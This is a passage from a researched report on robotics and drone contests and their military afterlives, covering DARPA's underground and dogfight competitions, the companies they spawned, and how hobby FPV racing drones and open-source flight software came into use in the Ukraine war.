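Finally, the supervisor sent DARPA each object's type and position. DARPA capped the number of reports, so teams could not simply guess, and each false detection wasted a report. *NeBula* gives the cap as 25 reports for 20 objects, while *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021), from a Czech-Canadian team, gives it as 40 reports a run. According to the same Czech-Canadian paper, a team lost a point if it reported the same object twice, which could happen when two robots placed the object slightly differently.

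### The underground final

DARPA held qualifying rounds in tunnels and in urban underground spaces. It cancelled the cave round because of COVID-19, so the Australians staged their own in Queensland. The final combined all three settings in one course.

CERBERUS, a group of American and European institutions, and CSIRO Data61 both scored 23 points, but CERBERUS won the tie-break because it had scored its last point earlier. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), CERBERUS reported its last object with more than a minute left and CSIRO with under 30 seconds left, so the gap was probably well under two minutes. CERBERUS had concentrated on walking robots for its ground team, and it brought four quadrupeds to the final, according to *ArtPlanner* (2023).

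Supervisors still did a good deal of the work. Team MARBLE, which came third with 18 points, intervened manually five times during its final run, and seven of its points came from the robots' first-person camera images. The team's paper, *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), reports that radio conditions were better than expected and the team took advantage of them. Even so, one person supervising a group of robots on an unknown course is a clear advance on the 2015 final, where trained operators guided a single robot through tasks they had rehearsed.

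### Disaster response and military use

DARPA justified the Robotics Challenge by noting that the Pentagon's strategic plan assigns humanitarian and disaster-relief operations to the armed forces. It mentioned no combat use on the contest's pages. For the Subterranean Challenge, DARPA cited both combat operations and disaster response, since soldiers and rescuers both need to know what is in a tunnel before they enter it. Entrants often mentioned only the civilian purpose. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), by members of the Czech-Canadian team, describes the contest as a way to advance search-and-rescue robotics.

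The contests had a real civilian purpose, which probably also made them easier for foreign universities to join. IEEE Spectrum reported that DARPA made "huge efforts" to attract non-American entrants to the Robotics Challenge, and 11 of the 23 teams in its final came from abroad. DARPA also funded some foreign teams. After the Czech-Canadian team did well in the qualifying rounds, DARPA paid for its preparation for the underground final, and the team bought better hardware. The simulated contest admitted groups that could not afford robots.

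DARPA is a military agency, so accepting its money was a problem for some researchers in Japan, whatever the task.

### SCHAFT leaves the university, then the contest

SCHAFT's founders, Junichi Urata and Yuto Nakanishi, had spent about a decade building humanoid robots at the University of Tokyo's JSK laboratory. Their main advance was a liquid-cooled electric motor that delivered high power without overheating. According to IEEE Spectrum, they wanted to enter the Robotics Challenge but, as university researchers, could not accept money from a military agency, so they resigned and started a company.

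DARPA's spending records complicate this account because they list a $1,281,775 grant to the University of Tokyo for the Robotics Challenge, dated 28 September 2012, and no award to SCHAFT that year. The founders may have applied while they were still at the university, and the money may have moved to the company later. The restriction may also have been looser than reported. IEEE Spectrum had to assemble its account from research papers and earlier interviews because SCHAFT had stopped talking to reporters. The founders did leave, and the reason given is plausible, but because of the grant, the case doesn't prove that there was a strict ban.

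The laboratory evidently found the contest itself acceptable, since a team named NEDO-JSK, after a Japanese government funding agency and the laboratory, competed in the 2015 final and scored four points.

SCHAFT struggled to raise money from Japanese investors before an incubator and an investment company backed it. Google approached it in mid-2013 and bought it before the December trials. In March 2014 SCHAFT moved to the contest's self-funded track, Live Science reported in *Google-Owned Company Rejects Military Funds for Robotics Contest*. By late June it had withdrawn from the contest to work on its first commercial product, according to DARPA. Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed SCHAFT in 2018.

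Reports at the time suggested that Google wanted to avoid financial ties to the American military. However, Popular Science's *Google Rumored to be Pulling its Team From the DARPA Robotics Challenge* noted that Google would honour an existing $10.8 million agreement under which Boston Dynamics, which Google had also bought, built and maintained robots for the same contest. The article also quoted Brian Gerkey, a maker of free robot software, who offered a commercial explanation. He said military sales brought higher margins but could never match the volume of consumer products.

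Robohub, a robotics news site, reported that DARPA would judge the contest partly by the commercial investment it inspired. By that measure, Google's purchase was a success. The purchase also removed the strongest team from the final and moved its engineers towards civilian products, much as Google's hiring had done after the car races.

### KAIST's victory and the boycott

SCHAFT's decision to refuse DARPA's money helped KAIST, the eventual winner. KAIST had scored only eight of 32 points in the 2013 trials and missed the top eight. DARPA's *Field of Competitors Expands for DRC Finals* (2014) announced that SCHAFT's decision had opened places for three more teams, including KAIST. The other two became eligible for up to $500,000 each, but KAIST continued without DARPA funding and in June 2014 was the only one of the 11 confirmed finalists to do so.

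KAIST's win is therefore better evidence for prizes than the Urban Challenge, where DARPA had funded all three winners in advance. But KAIST's team had professional expertise. KAIST College of Engineering (2015) credits the victory to two professors' groups and to Rainbow, the university spin-off that built the robots.

In February 2018 KAIST opened a Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. Korean media reported that its projects included unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, organised a boycott in response. More than 50 researchers from about 30 countries signed his *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories said they would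 not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

Shin responded quickly in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute (2018), an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI. He said the centre did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories accepted this and called off the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*.

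The threat got the signatories what they asked for. They had not asked KAIST to close the centre, end its partnership with Hanwha or admit inspectors, and their wording left room for weapons under human control. It is unclear whether the 2015 contest had anything to do with the centre. The winning team came largely from mechanical engineering and computer vision, and no published account of the dispute connects the team with Hanwha. The case shows that a university can win a rescue-robot contest and later take up weapons-related research, but not that one led to the other.

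### What the teams published

The Robotics Challenge left a fairly open record. Atkeson and colleagues published an analysis of the teams' reports on their own failures. For *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017), 20 of the 23 finalists agreed to let researchers watch their operators at work. In 2012, DARPA also awarded contracts worth about $2 million to the Open Source Robotics Foundation, which develops free tools for programming and simulating robots. SCHAFT, however, deleted technical information from its website and tried to keep photographers away from its robot after Google bought it.

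The underground teams published long papers on how their systems mapped, moved and communicated, including what went wrong. MARBLE also released the data from its final run. Few laboratories can afford to send a group of robots into a large underground course, so the data are valuable to other researchers for testing new mapping software, and armed forces anywhere can use them too.

### From underground robots to defence customers

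Several entrants turned their work into businesses, and the two best-documented companies now have military customers or are looking for them.

FieldAI, based in California, came directly out of the contest. Its chief executive, Ali Agha, led CoSTAR, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's team, and its technology chief, David Fan, was the team's chief technologist. CoSTAR won the urban qualifying round in 2020 and came fifth in the final. Cen (2026), in *FieldAI*, a company profile for the investment firm Contrary, reports that Agha and Fan took the autonomy stack they had built for the contest into RACER, a DARPA research programme for fast off-road vehicles, and founded FieldAI in January 2023. In August 2025 the company announced $405 million in funding at a valuation of more than $2 billion. It sells software that lets other companies' robots work without maps or satellite positioning.

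The contest also helped FieldAI commercially. Boston Dynamics founder Marc Raibert says in his company's *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* that he has known Agha's team since it won the urban round with Boston Dynamics' Spot robots. Boston Dynamics and FieldAI are now partners, mainly on construction sites.

FieldAI has a separate subsidiary, FieldAI Federal, for government and defence work. The subsidiary and Detroit Defense have announced a partnership to bring autonomy to military equipment, including older systems. Cen names construction customers but no defence contract. RACER gave the technology a second round of military research money, a step towards adoption, but there is no public sign yet that the armed forces have bought it in quantity.

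Emesent, an Australian company, has gone further with military customers, though it owes less to the contest. It spun out of CSIRO in 2018, before the first qualifying round, and competed as a partner in CSIRO's team. Its main product, Hovermap, is a laser mapping device that a person can carry or mount on a drone. The National Reconstruction Fund Corporation, an Australian state investor that has lent Emesent money, says Hovermap is used at more than 200 mine sites and that defence customers use it for mapping and recovery after combat.

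In April 2026 the US Army chose Hovermap as one of six winners of a technology competition in Miami. Emesent (2026) advertised it there as a way for soldiers to understand their surroundings where satellite positioning, communications or human access may be limited. DARPA had built the same conditions into its underground course. Mining and construction remain Emesent's largest markets, but DroneXL (2026) reported in July that military reconnaissance was the company's fastest-developing opportunity and that the company would spend some of its new capital on increasing production to meet that demand.

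## The AlphaDogfight Trials: from a simulated contest to armed aircraft programmes

The AlphaDogfight Trials, which ran from November 2019 to August 2020, were only about combat, whereas DARPA presented its underground contest as preparation for both combat and disasters. Eight teams wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in a dogfight, a close-range duel between aircraft. The winning program then beat a human fighter pilot 5 to 0. The company that later bought the winner is now one of three competing to write the main software for the US Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft.

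### How DARPA chose the teams

The Trials were far less open than the desert races. A research consortium called ARCNet invited proposals in the summer of 2019, and DARPA picked eight teams from a larger pool (DARPA, 2019). DARPA offered no prize money, so the Trials fit the definition of a prize competition only loosely. Entrants competed for reputation and the chance to show their work to possible military customers. Dan Javorsek, the air force officer who managed the contest for DARPA, called the match against a human pilot the "grand prize".

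Lockheed Martin was the largest of the eight entrants. The others were Aurora Flight Sciences (a Boeing subsidiary), the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Perspecta Labs, SoarTech, EpiSci, physicsAI and Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland. One of the firms had only four people.

DARPA used the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare more developers to bid for its upcoming Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger programme to automate air combat and build pilots' trust in the software. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the Trials. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, by APL staff DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), describes two rounds against the laboratory's own programs, then a practice tournament between the teams in May 2020 and a three-day final that August.

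### The simulated dogfight

The simulator used JSBSim, free software that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. Fifty times per simulated second, each program received data on the fight and set the throttle and control surfaces, such as the rudder.

The only weapon was a gun, and the simulator did not model its bullets. As Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain, an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the rule was:

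damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

An opponent 500 feet away took damage at the full rate, and one 1,750 feet away took damage at half that rate. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

Each program received its own position, speed and orientation. It also received its opponent's position, speed, orientation, rate of turn and remaining health, without sensor error.

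Heron won its semi-final against Aurora by 17 kills to 2 and the final against Lockheed by 16 to 4. It then faced a District of Columbia Air National Guard pilot with the call sign Banger. He had recently graduated from the air force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset, and neither side had an advantage at the start of any of the five fights. Heron's program won mostly with accurate shots as the two aircraft first met. In the fifth fight Banger survived those early passes with aggressive manoeuvres, but still lost.

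Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the same course 5 to 0, though that result attracted much less attention. Beating a human under these rules therefore did not require anything unique to Heron.

### How the programs learned

The entries ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. Pope and colleagues describe Lockheed's entry in detail, and DeMay and colleagues explain how APL trained the opponents it supplied. Lockheed and APL both used reinforcement learning.

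One problem was finding good opponents. A program that practises against a single opponent may learn tricks that work against nobody else, so APL used self-play, in which a program fights earlier versions of itself. APL kept a library of these versions. When the newest one won often enough, the system added a frozen copy to the library and training continued. The system used the Elo rating system from chess to choose stronger opponents more often, but kept some weaker ones for variety.

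The other difficulty was that the simulator rewarded only damage. An untrained program flying almost at random will rarely point its aircraft's nose within a degree of an opponent at the right distance, so it may never score and never learn. Developers can start with easier fights or use reward shaping, which gives smaller rewards for useful steps along the way. DeMay and colleagues warned that shaping can encourage unintended behaviour and keep a program from finding better tactics than its designers know.

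Lockheed used a good deal of shaping, with advice from fighter pilots. Its entry was hierarchical, meaning that one program chose among three others, each trained to fly the whole fight in a different style. The first tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. Leaving out some smaller terms, its reward for position was:

- about 1 − θ/180 when it was directly behind the opponent
- about −1 when it was directly in front of the opponent

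Here θ is the angle in degrees between the nose of the program's aircraft and the opponent. A program earned close to the maximum of 1 when its aircraft was behind the opponent and pointed straight at it.

The other two programs were shooters. Their main positional term was a penalty of (θ/180)^(4/9), which depends only on where the program's own aircraft is pointing, not on which way the opponent is facing, so they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. One shooter received a larger reward for close shots, which do the most damage but leave it exposed to a counterattack. The other received the same reward at any range and fought more cautiously.

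Ten times a second, the selector chose which of the three pilots should fly. Lockheed trained the pilots first, for up to a month each, then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week. If Lockheed had trained everything together, the selector would have had to learn while the pilots' behaviour kept changing. The selector's reward depended mostly on damage given and taken, so it stayed close to the real score.

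The team tested each version in 300 fights against three of its own earlier programs. The first version won 52 more fights than it lost, and the version Lockheed entered won 134 more than it lost. The program improved steadily in these tests, but only against opponents from the same laboratory.

The software was also sensitive to the hardware it ran on. The same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on a different model of graphics processor. These differences recurred 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. Lockheed fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

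### Why 5 to 0 overstated the software's ability

Heron's program always had the opponent's exact position and movements, whereas a real fighter pilot has to find the opponent and estimate its movements from radar, other sensors and eyesight, any of which can be wrong. Justin Mock, an air force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast, called the program's aim "superhuman" but said the simulation was still a long way from real F-16 combat training, Aviation Today (2020) reported. APL tried to give Banger equivalent information on his display, but he had to read it and react, while the program could use all of it 50 times a second.

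The fights also left out missiles, wingmen, ground defences and jamming. Missiles can decide an air battle before the pilots see each other. The software had shown skill at close-range dogfighting, which is not the most important part of air combat today.

Heron's main tactic, the head-on gun attack, is the hardest part of its performance to take at face value. GTRI (2020), the Georgia Tech team's institute, noted that Heron won by facing its opponents and shooting, a method fighter pilots don't typically use. American training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because the jets could collide. Two jets flying towards each other, each at 400 knots, close at about 1,350 feet a second. They would cross the simulator's firing zone in less than two seconds, and at 500 feet they would be less than half a second from colliding. Lockheed's published reward did not penalise that risk, though Heron's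 may have been different. The programs had no lives to protect, but Banger had habits from years of training under rules meant to keep pilots alive.

An air force might still accept the tactic's risk of collision if its own aircraft had nobody on board. But the match consisted of five fights between a program built for this game and one pilot who was new to it. GTRI pointed out that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality, and Banger lasted longest in the last fight, which may mean he was starting to adapt.

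### What the sponsor said it wanted

DARPA did not claim that software was ready to replace pilots. Javorsek said the program had beaten a human consistently "in this limited environment", and C4ISRNET quoted a DARPA warning against treating the result as definitive. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek said the aim was to earn fighter pilots' respect. In ACE, software would handle tasks such as dogfighting while the pilot on board directed the wider battle.

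DARPA had announced the same aims in October 2019, before the first round. The evidence is better for attracting new suppliers than for building pilots' trust, where it is thin. Heron and physicsAI, neither a traditional Pentagon supplier, finished in the top four and later won ACE contracts. APL judged the Trials on whether software could learn to dogfight, whether the contest could attract different kinds of companies, and whether the format would speed up development. It answered yes to all three questions, but none of them covered what pilots thought. A lopsided win using attacks that pilots are told not to make could impress them or put them off.

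About 10,000 people from 93 countries registered to watch the final, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020), and the recording later passed 440,000 views on YouTube. Lockheed's paper, which Javorsek co-wrote, published the reward equations and training settings, but APL's final report to DARPA was for official use only.

### Air Combat Evolution and the X-62A

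In November 2020, DARPA (2020) announced ACE contracts for dogfighting software with Boeing, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron and physicsAI. All but Boeing had competed in the Trials, and Boeing owned another entrant. SoarTech received an ACE contract to measure pilots' trust, and Lockheed received one to analyse data from large exercises. Perspecta Labs was the only one of the eight Trials entrants with no role in ACE, either directly or through a parent company. The software now had to handle fights of two aircraft against one and two against two, first in simulation, then on small drones and finally on full-sized aircraft.

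DARPA had planned to use L-39 training jets for that last stage, but the software flew instead in the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some used software from ACE, and others used software from the laboratory's own Autonomous Air Combat Operations project, which did not originate in the Trials.

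In autumn 2023 the X-62A flew against human-piloted F-16s. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) called these flights the first such tests in the air. After the simulated victory, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The simulation-to-reality gap was probably only one reason for these changes, since an aircraft with people nearby also needs software to keep it within safety limits.

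ACE then led to VENOM, a project that fits ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and software control. DARPA (2026) announced in July that one of these aircraft was flying under AI control, with a pilot in the cockpit to monitor it. The VENOM fleet will test software for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, DARPA's programme for combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, which is much closer to modern air warfare than the gun duels of 2020.

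### Heron, Shield AI and the uncrewed wingmen

Shield AI, a San Diego company that makes military drones and autonomy software called Hivemind, bought Heron in 2021. It was later one of ACE's partners in the X-62A work. Shield AI is now competing for work on a much larger programme, the air force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. These are uncrewed jets that will accompany fighters such as the F-35 and carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with little direction from the fighter's pilot.

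In June 2026 the air force ordered the first production aircraft, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. It wants more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. The price is classified, but an official put it at under roughly $30 million per aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

The U.S. Air Force is buying the software separately. Its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that may sell it software licences over six years, and three that received money for a first six-month phase of competition. A common, government-owned design standard is meant to let any company's software run on either aircraft.

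| Company | Part in the AlphaDogfight Trials | Funded for the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril | none | yes |
| RTX Collins Aerospace | none | yes |
| Shield AI | bought the winner, Heron | yes |
| Lockheed Martin | runner-up | no |
| General Atomics | none | no |
| Northrop Grumman | none | no |

After the first phase, which should end around December 2026, the air force will narrow the field to two companies or even one. It plans to choose the main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives pilots and other operators what they need. This arrangement is similar to a prize, although the companies also receive development funding.

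All three funded companies have flown their software, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026). Comoglio's *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (2026) reports that Hivemind flew several of the aircraft in formation on 26 October 2026. The aircraft also practised tactics for air combat beyond visual range, according to Stassis's *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026).

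### What descends from the contest

The link from the Trials to ACE is well documented. DARPA said the companies it hired would build on the dogfighting software shown in the contest, and ACE led directly to the X-62A dogfights and the VENOM aircraft. Shield AI's purchase of Heron also links the Trials to the new wingmen, but there is no public evidence that the version of Hivemind flying on them contains software from Heron's 2020 entry. Shield AI was already developing Hivemind before the purchase, and formation flying and long-range combat are different tasks from winning a gun duel.

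Anduril and Collins have an even weaker connection to the Trials. Their software also flies combat aircraft without a human at the controls, but neither company took part. They may have benefited from what the air force learned. Officials said in 2024 that the X-62A tests could help refine plans for the wingmen, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The tests would then have influenced the air force's plans, but that influence is hard to trace in particular products.

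Most of the people stayed in defence, unlike the winners of the car races. Within months, seven of the eight entrants had a place in ACE, counting Aurora through Boeing. Adrian Pope and Lee Ritholtz, who co-wrote the Lockheed paper, moved to Primordial Labs, which makes voice-control software for drones. This is weaker evidence of recruitment than it seems, because DARPA had selected the teams through a defence research consortium.

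Even Heron had done some Pentagon work before. It had held a minor subcontract on Skyborg, an air force project for cheap autonomous drones, through APL, the laboratory that hosted the Trials. Four days after the final, Heron's vice president of research, Brett Darcey, told Janes that the company wanted a larger part in the project (*Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*).

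## Human drone racing and the first-person-view attack drone

Hobbyists built drone racing for fun, whereas DARPA set up the AlphaDogfight Trials to find new suppliers of military software. Some racing parts and software were later used in war, and some people from the sport took part in it.

A *first-person-view (FPV) drone* is a small drone that a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera, usually through goggles. Nick Horbaczewski, then head of the Drone Racing League, a professional circuit, told Fortune (2016) that the first signs of drone racing came out of Australia in about 2012. Two years later enthusiasts were using online forums to work out how to build the drones and where to race them. In Ukraine both armies now load similar aircraft with explosives and crash them into vehicles, bunkers and buildings.

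### What racing and attack drones have in common

Besides motors and a battery, the main parts of a racing drone are a frame, a flight controller, a video link and a radio link. Attack drones have the same parts. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, an account of six months on a Ukrainian attack-drone team, Jajcay (2025) traces these drones to races and aerobatic displays. The team's drones had frames measuring 7 to 12 inches a side and carried up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. Each sortie cost about $500 in materials.

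The flight controller is a small computer with motion sensors. *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* (2021) explains that the pilot's sticks set the total thrust and how fast the drone should rotate about each axis. The controller compares the requested rotation with the measured rotation and changes the speed of individual motors to reduce the difference. When the pilot centres the stick, the drone stops rotating but stays tilted, so it keeps moving in that direction, whereas a beginner's camera drone would level itself and hover. The racing set-up allows very sharp turns but makes the drone hard to fly, and attack drones inherited this problem. Jajcay found that these attack drones could not really hover or linger over a target, and that a highly proficient pilot could take months to train.

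Jajcay's drones sent the camera's picture to the goggles over an unencrypted analogue video link. In busy sectors, as many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies, so crews sometimes waited half an hour to take off. Racers can agree beforehand who gets which channel, but crews at the front were also competing with Russian drones that used the same channels.

The radio link carries the pilot's commands. One popular system, ExpressLRS, is free software that its developers say they designed to be "the best FPV Racing link". It sends up to 1,000 packets of data a second at 2.4 GHz, or up to 200 a second at 900 MHz, where the signal penetrates obstacles better. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 3 centimetres between packets at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. The developers kept the packets short to reduce delay, which racers care about most. Short packets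 also increase range, which matters to a military crew up to 10 kilometres from its drone.

Most of the hardware comes from China. RUSI, a British defence institute, lists flight controllers, motors and sensors among the Chinese components ubiquitous in small drones (2025). HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, found a hobby FPV camera in a Russian decoy and reconnaissance drone.

### Open-source software at the front

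Betaflight, the free software that runs many flight controllers, also comes from the racing and aerobatic hobby. A Swedish master sergeant writing for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences reports that an "overwhelming majority" of drones on both sides in Ukraine rely on open-source programs such as Betaflight and ExpressLRS. Anyone may change the code, and Russian volunteers have done so.

A Russian group that had started out collecting donations for army units began modifying ExpressLRS in 2024 and called the result TLRS, said to stand for "Totalitarian LRS". TLRS let pilots choose from a much wider range of frequencies than the standard version, which keeps to those that peacetime rules allow. Ukrainian operators had learned to imitate a Russian pilot's signal and switch off the drone's motors in mid-air. The group says it changed how the link hops between frequencies to make the signal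 harder to fake. It also disabled the mid-air shutdown, so Russian pilots couldn't stop their own drones once the motors were armed, and some people were injured.

The same group maintains a version of Betaflight. Its December 2025 release reportedly warns the pilot when the drone receives a shutdown command, a sign that Ukrainian electronic warfare is nearby. The group issued updates every month or every two weeks, apparently in response to reports from the front. The master sergeant counted at least 25 Russian builds of such software, about four of which were updated regularly in 2025.

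Work on the civilian version of Betaflight still helps both armies. A recent official release added functions that hold a drone's position and altitude, and Russian programmers have begun exploring how to use them.

ArduPilot, the third major program, came from a branch of the hobby other than racing. It is a general autopilot for aeroplanes, helicopters, ground vehicles and submarines as well as multirotor drones. In Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, Ukraine's security service used ArduPilot on FPV drones, a type of aircraft that racers had developed. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes ArduPilot co-creator Chris Anderson: "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." According to It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*, more than 100 FPV drones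 took part, and Ukrainian reports claimed that 41 aircraft were destroyed or damaged.

### What developers and sellers say about weapons

Seven years earlier, ArduPilot's developers had adopted a code of conduct that forbids team members to knowingly support the "weaponization" of systems using the software (ArduPilot 2018). The project can reject code or ban a contributor, but it cannot enforce the rule on outsiders who download the software. In a forum thread called *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a team member acknowledged that people were using ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts and that the developers could do little except refuse to support or advertise it. Another participant was uneasy that the software helps hobbyists drop bags of flour on a target, since dropping a bomb takes the same calculation.

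Betaflight and ExpressLRS appear to have published no comparable rule.

Some hardware sellers have also objected. iFlight (2023), a Chinese maker of FPV drones, said it opposed combat use and did not sell to countries at war. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* rules out sales for weapons or military drones. Such policies are hard to enforce once parts reach online shops. CUAV, another Chinese company, announced restrictions on exports to Russia and Ukraine in October 2022, yet HUR found that CUAV had made nearly half the onboard systems in the Russian drone with the hobby camera.

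### From racing to arms companies

Neros, a drone maker in El Segundo, California, is the clearest case of racers entering the arms business. Its founders, Soren Monroe-Anderson and Olaf Hichwa, met as professional-level racers. At the time, both were in high school and ran businesses selling drone components, according to *Partnering with Neros* by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. Neither went to university.

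Monroe-Anderson had met Ukrainian soldiers online, and in mid-2023 he urged Hichwa to help build drones for them. The Star's *Sky’s the limit for drone whizzes* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times, describes how the two men assembled dozens of drones and took them to Kyiv. Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, told them they would need to make at least 5,000 a month to supply Ukraine.

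The Pentagon turned Neros away at first, but it had few alternatives. Major Steven Atkinson of the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab had looked for American-made FPV drones costing under $2,000 and found none until he came across Neros. By late 2025 the company had raised $121 million and won a $17 million Marine Corps contract and an order for 6,000 drones for Ukraine. It has since won orders in the Pentagon's 2026 contests.

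Racing taught the founders to build fast, agile aircraft, but racing drones take skill to fly, and armies want drones that soldiers can learn to use quickly. Neros typically trains troops for five days. The founders had also bought nearly all their racing parts from Shenzhen, and Neros had to find other suppliers because American military contracts exclude critical Chinese components. In late 2025 it was making about 2,000 drones a month, a number that a Shenzhen factory Hichwa visited could make in two days.

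Ryan Gury followed a similar route. He co-founded the Drone Racing League in 2015 and designed its aircraft, then co-founded Performance Drone Works, which supplies American forces. The company's products include a $5,000 attack drone, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *From Racing League to Reconnaissance*. DroneXL (2026) calls the path from racing league to defence contractor "the template the Pentagon is funding". That seems too strong a claim to base on a handful of companies, although Neros alone has had a large effect on what American troops fly.

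There is less evidence of racers becoming combat pilots. Orato's *From film to war* (2024) describes an Argentine who flew camera drones for films before joining a Ukrainian battalion as an attack-drone pilot, but it does not show that he raced. Some people in the American army have gone from military service to competitive flying. Captain Nathan Rosenberger, an intelligence officer, is the main FPV pilot of the Army Drone Team, which the army formed in 2025 to compete against other services. By December 2025 he had been flying competitively for about a year and a half.

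### The air force's sponsorship of racing

The US Air Force saw racing mainly as a way to find recruits. It has sponsored the Drone Racing League since about 2017, well before FPV drones became common weapons. In 2023 it took on an official team pilot and put its name on the deck the racers fly from, according to DroneDJ's *US Air Force expands partnership with Drone Racing League* (2023). The league announced a US Air Force Miami Invitational for February 2025 at a baseball stadium, according to Advanced Television's *Drone Racing League announces championship event in Miami* (2024).

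In a Drone Racing League press release, the air force called the partnership "critical to boosting our recruiting pool". The league added that its fans were 23 times as likely as other Americans to follow the air force. But the league was selling the sponsorship, and people who already like military aircraft may also enjoy drone racing. Neither organisation said how many fans had enlisted.

### Contests for military drone operators

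American forces now hold contests for their own drone operators. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the Marine Corps combined a two-week competition on Okinawa in December 2025 with the certification of its first 12 attack-drone operators there.

The army held its first Best Drone Warfighter Competition in Huntsville, Alabama, from 17 to 19 February 2026. More than 200 people competed, according to *Army's Inaugural Drone Awards Competition Draws 200-Plus Participants* (2026). Only operators from invited army units could enter, and leaders of the Army Drone Team came to look for new members, as the organiser's page, Army Aviation Association of America's *Agile, Adaptive, Lethal*, explains. There were three events:

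- Best Operator was a head-to-head FPV race through an obstacle course.
- In Best Hunter-Killer Team, two soldiers camouflaged themselves, dragged a sled carrying a 145-pound dummy and covered 1,000 metres with their equipment. One then found targets with a reconnaissance drone, and the other flew up to five attack drones, one at a time, into nets.
- Best Innovation went to a drone that recognises downed drones and picks them up with a 3D-printed claw, sparing soldiers the risk.

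The winners received plaques, a prototype drone and a one-year agreement to help the Army Research Laboratory improve its design, according to the Washington Examiner's *Army’s first drone warfighter competition crowns winners* (2026).

In *Media Roundtable with Col. Nicholas Ryan* (Wright, 2026), Ryan, who led the contest, said the army wanted to identify its best operators, learn how they had become good, and train others the same way. The organisers borrowed an idea from televised racing and gave every racer the same drone, so that the result would depend on the pilot. They used the Neros Archer, which Neros donated. Some soldiers had never flown one and had about two hours to learn, and Ryan was impressed by how quickly they adapted.

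In the hunter-killer event, soldiers chosen for their flying often struggled to tell each other which target to hit and from what angle, a weakness the army had not expected. The contest had no jamming or live explosives, though Ryan wants jamming in later years.

Top Drone is the Pentagon's contest for all the services. It began in 2025 as a demonstration at an experimentation event, and in September 2026 the Pentagon handed it to the US National Drone Association, a non-profit founded by Marine veterans. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon taps USNDA to head its ‘Top Drone’ competitions*, reports that it will be the "primary venue" for finding the most skilled pilots. Officials also hope such contests will test equipment and spread tactics. The association planned its first overseas event for Germany in November 2026 and invited Ukrainian special operators, so, unlike the army's contest, it is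 open to some foreigners.

### Racing skill and success in combat

No published study appears to compare pilots' racing results with their combat records. After its first contests, the Army Drone Team began choosing members partly through a competition on a racing simulator. But Rosenberger, its fastest pilot, said in *Army Drone Team pilots showcase their speed and skill in national competition* (Herlick, 2025) that "the racing is not really tactically relevant", though he thought it taught precision, which is useful in combat. An army captain at Huntsville reported a strong correlation between soldiers' simulator scores and their live flying in training. That supports using simulators for selection, but flying in training doesn't test whether a pilot can hit a target under fire.

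Jajcay's records suggest a limit on how much flying skill could matter. They cover one team's sorties:

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target, but the warhead failed | about 10% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Lost to unannounced jamming by their own side | about 3% |
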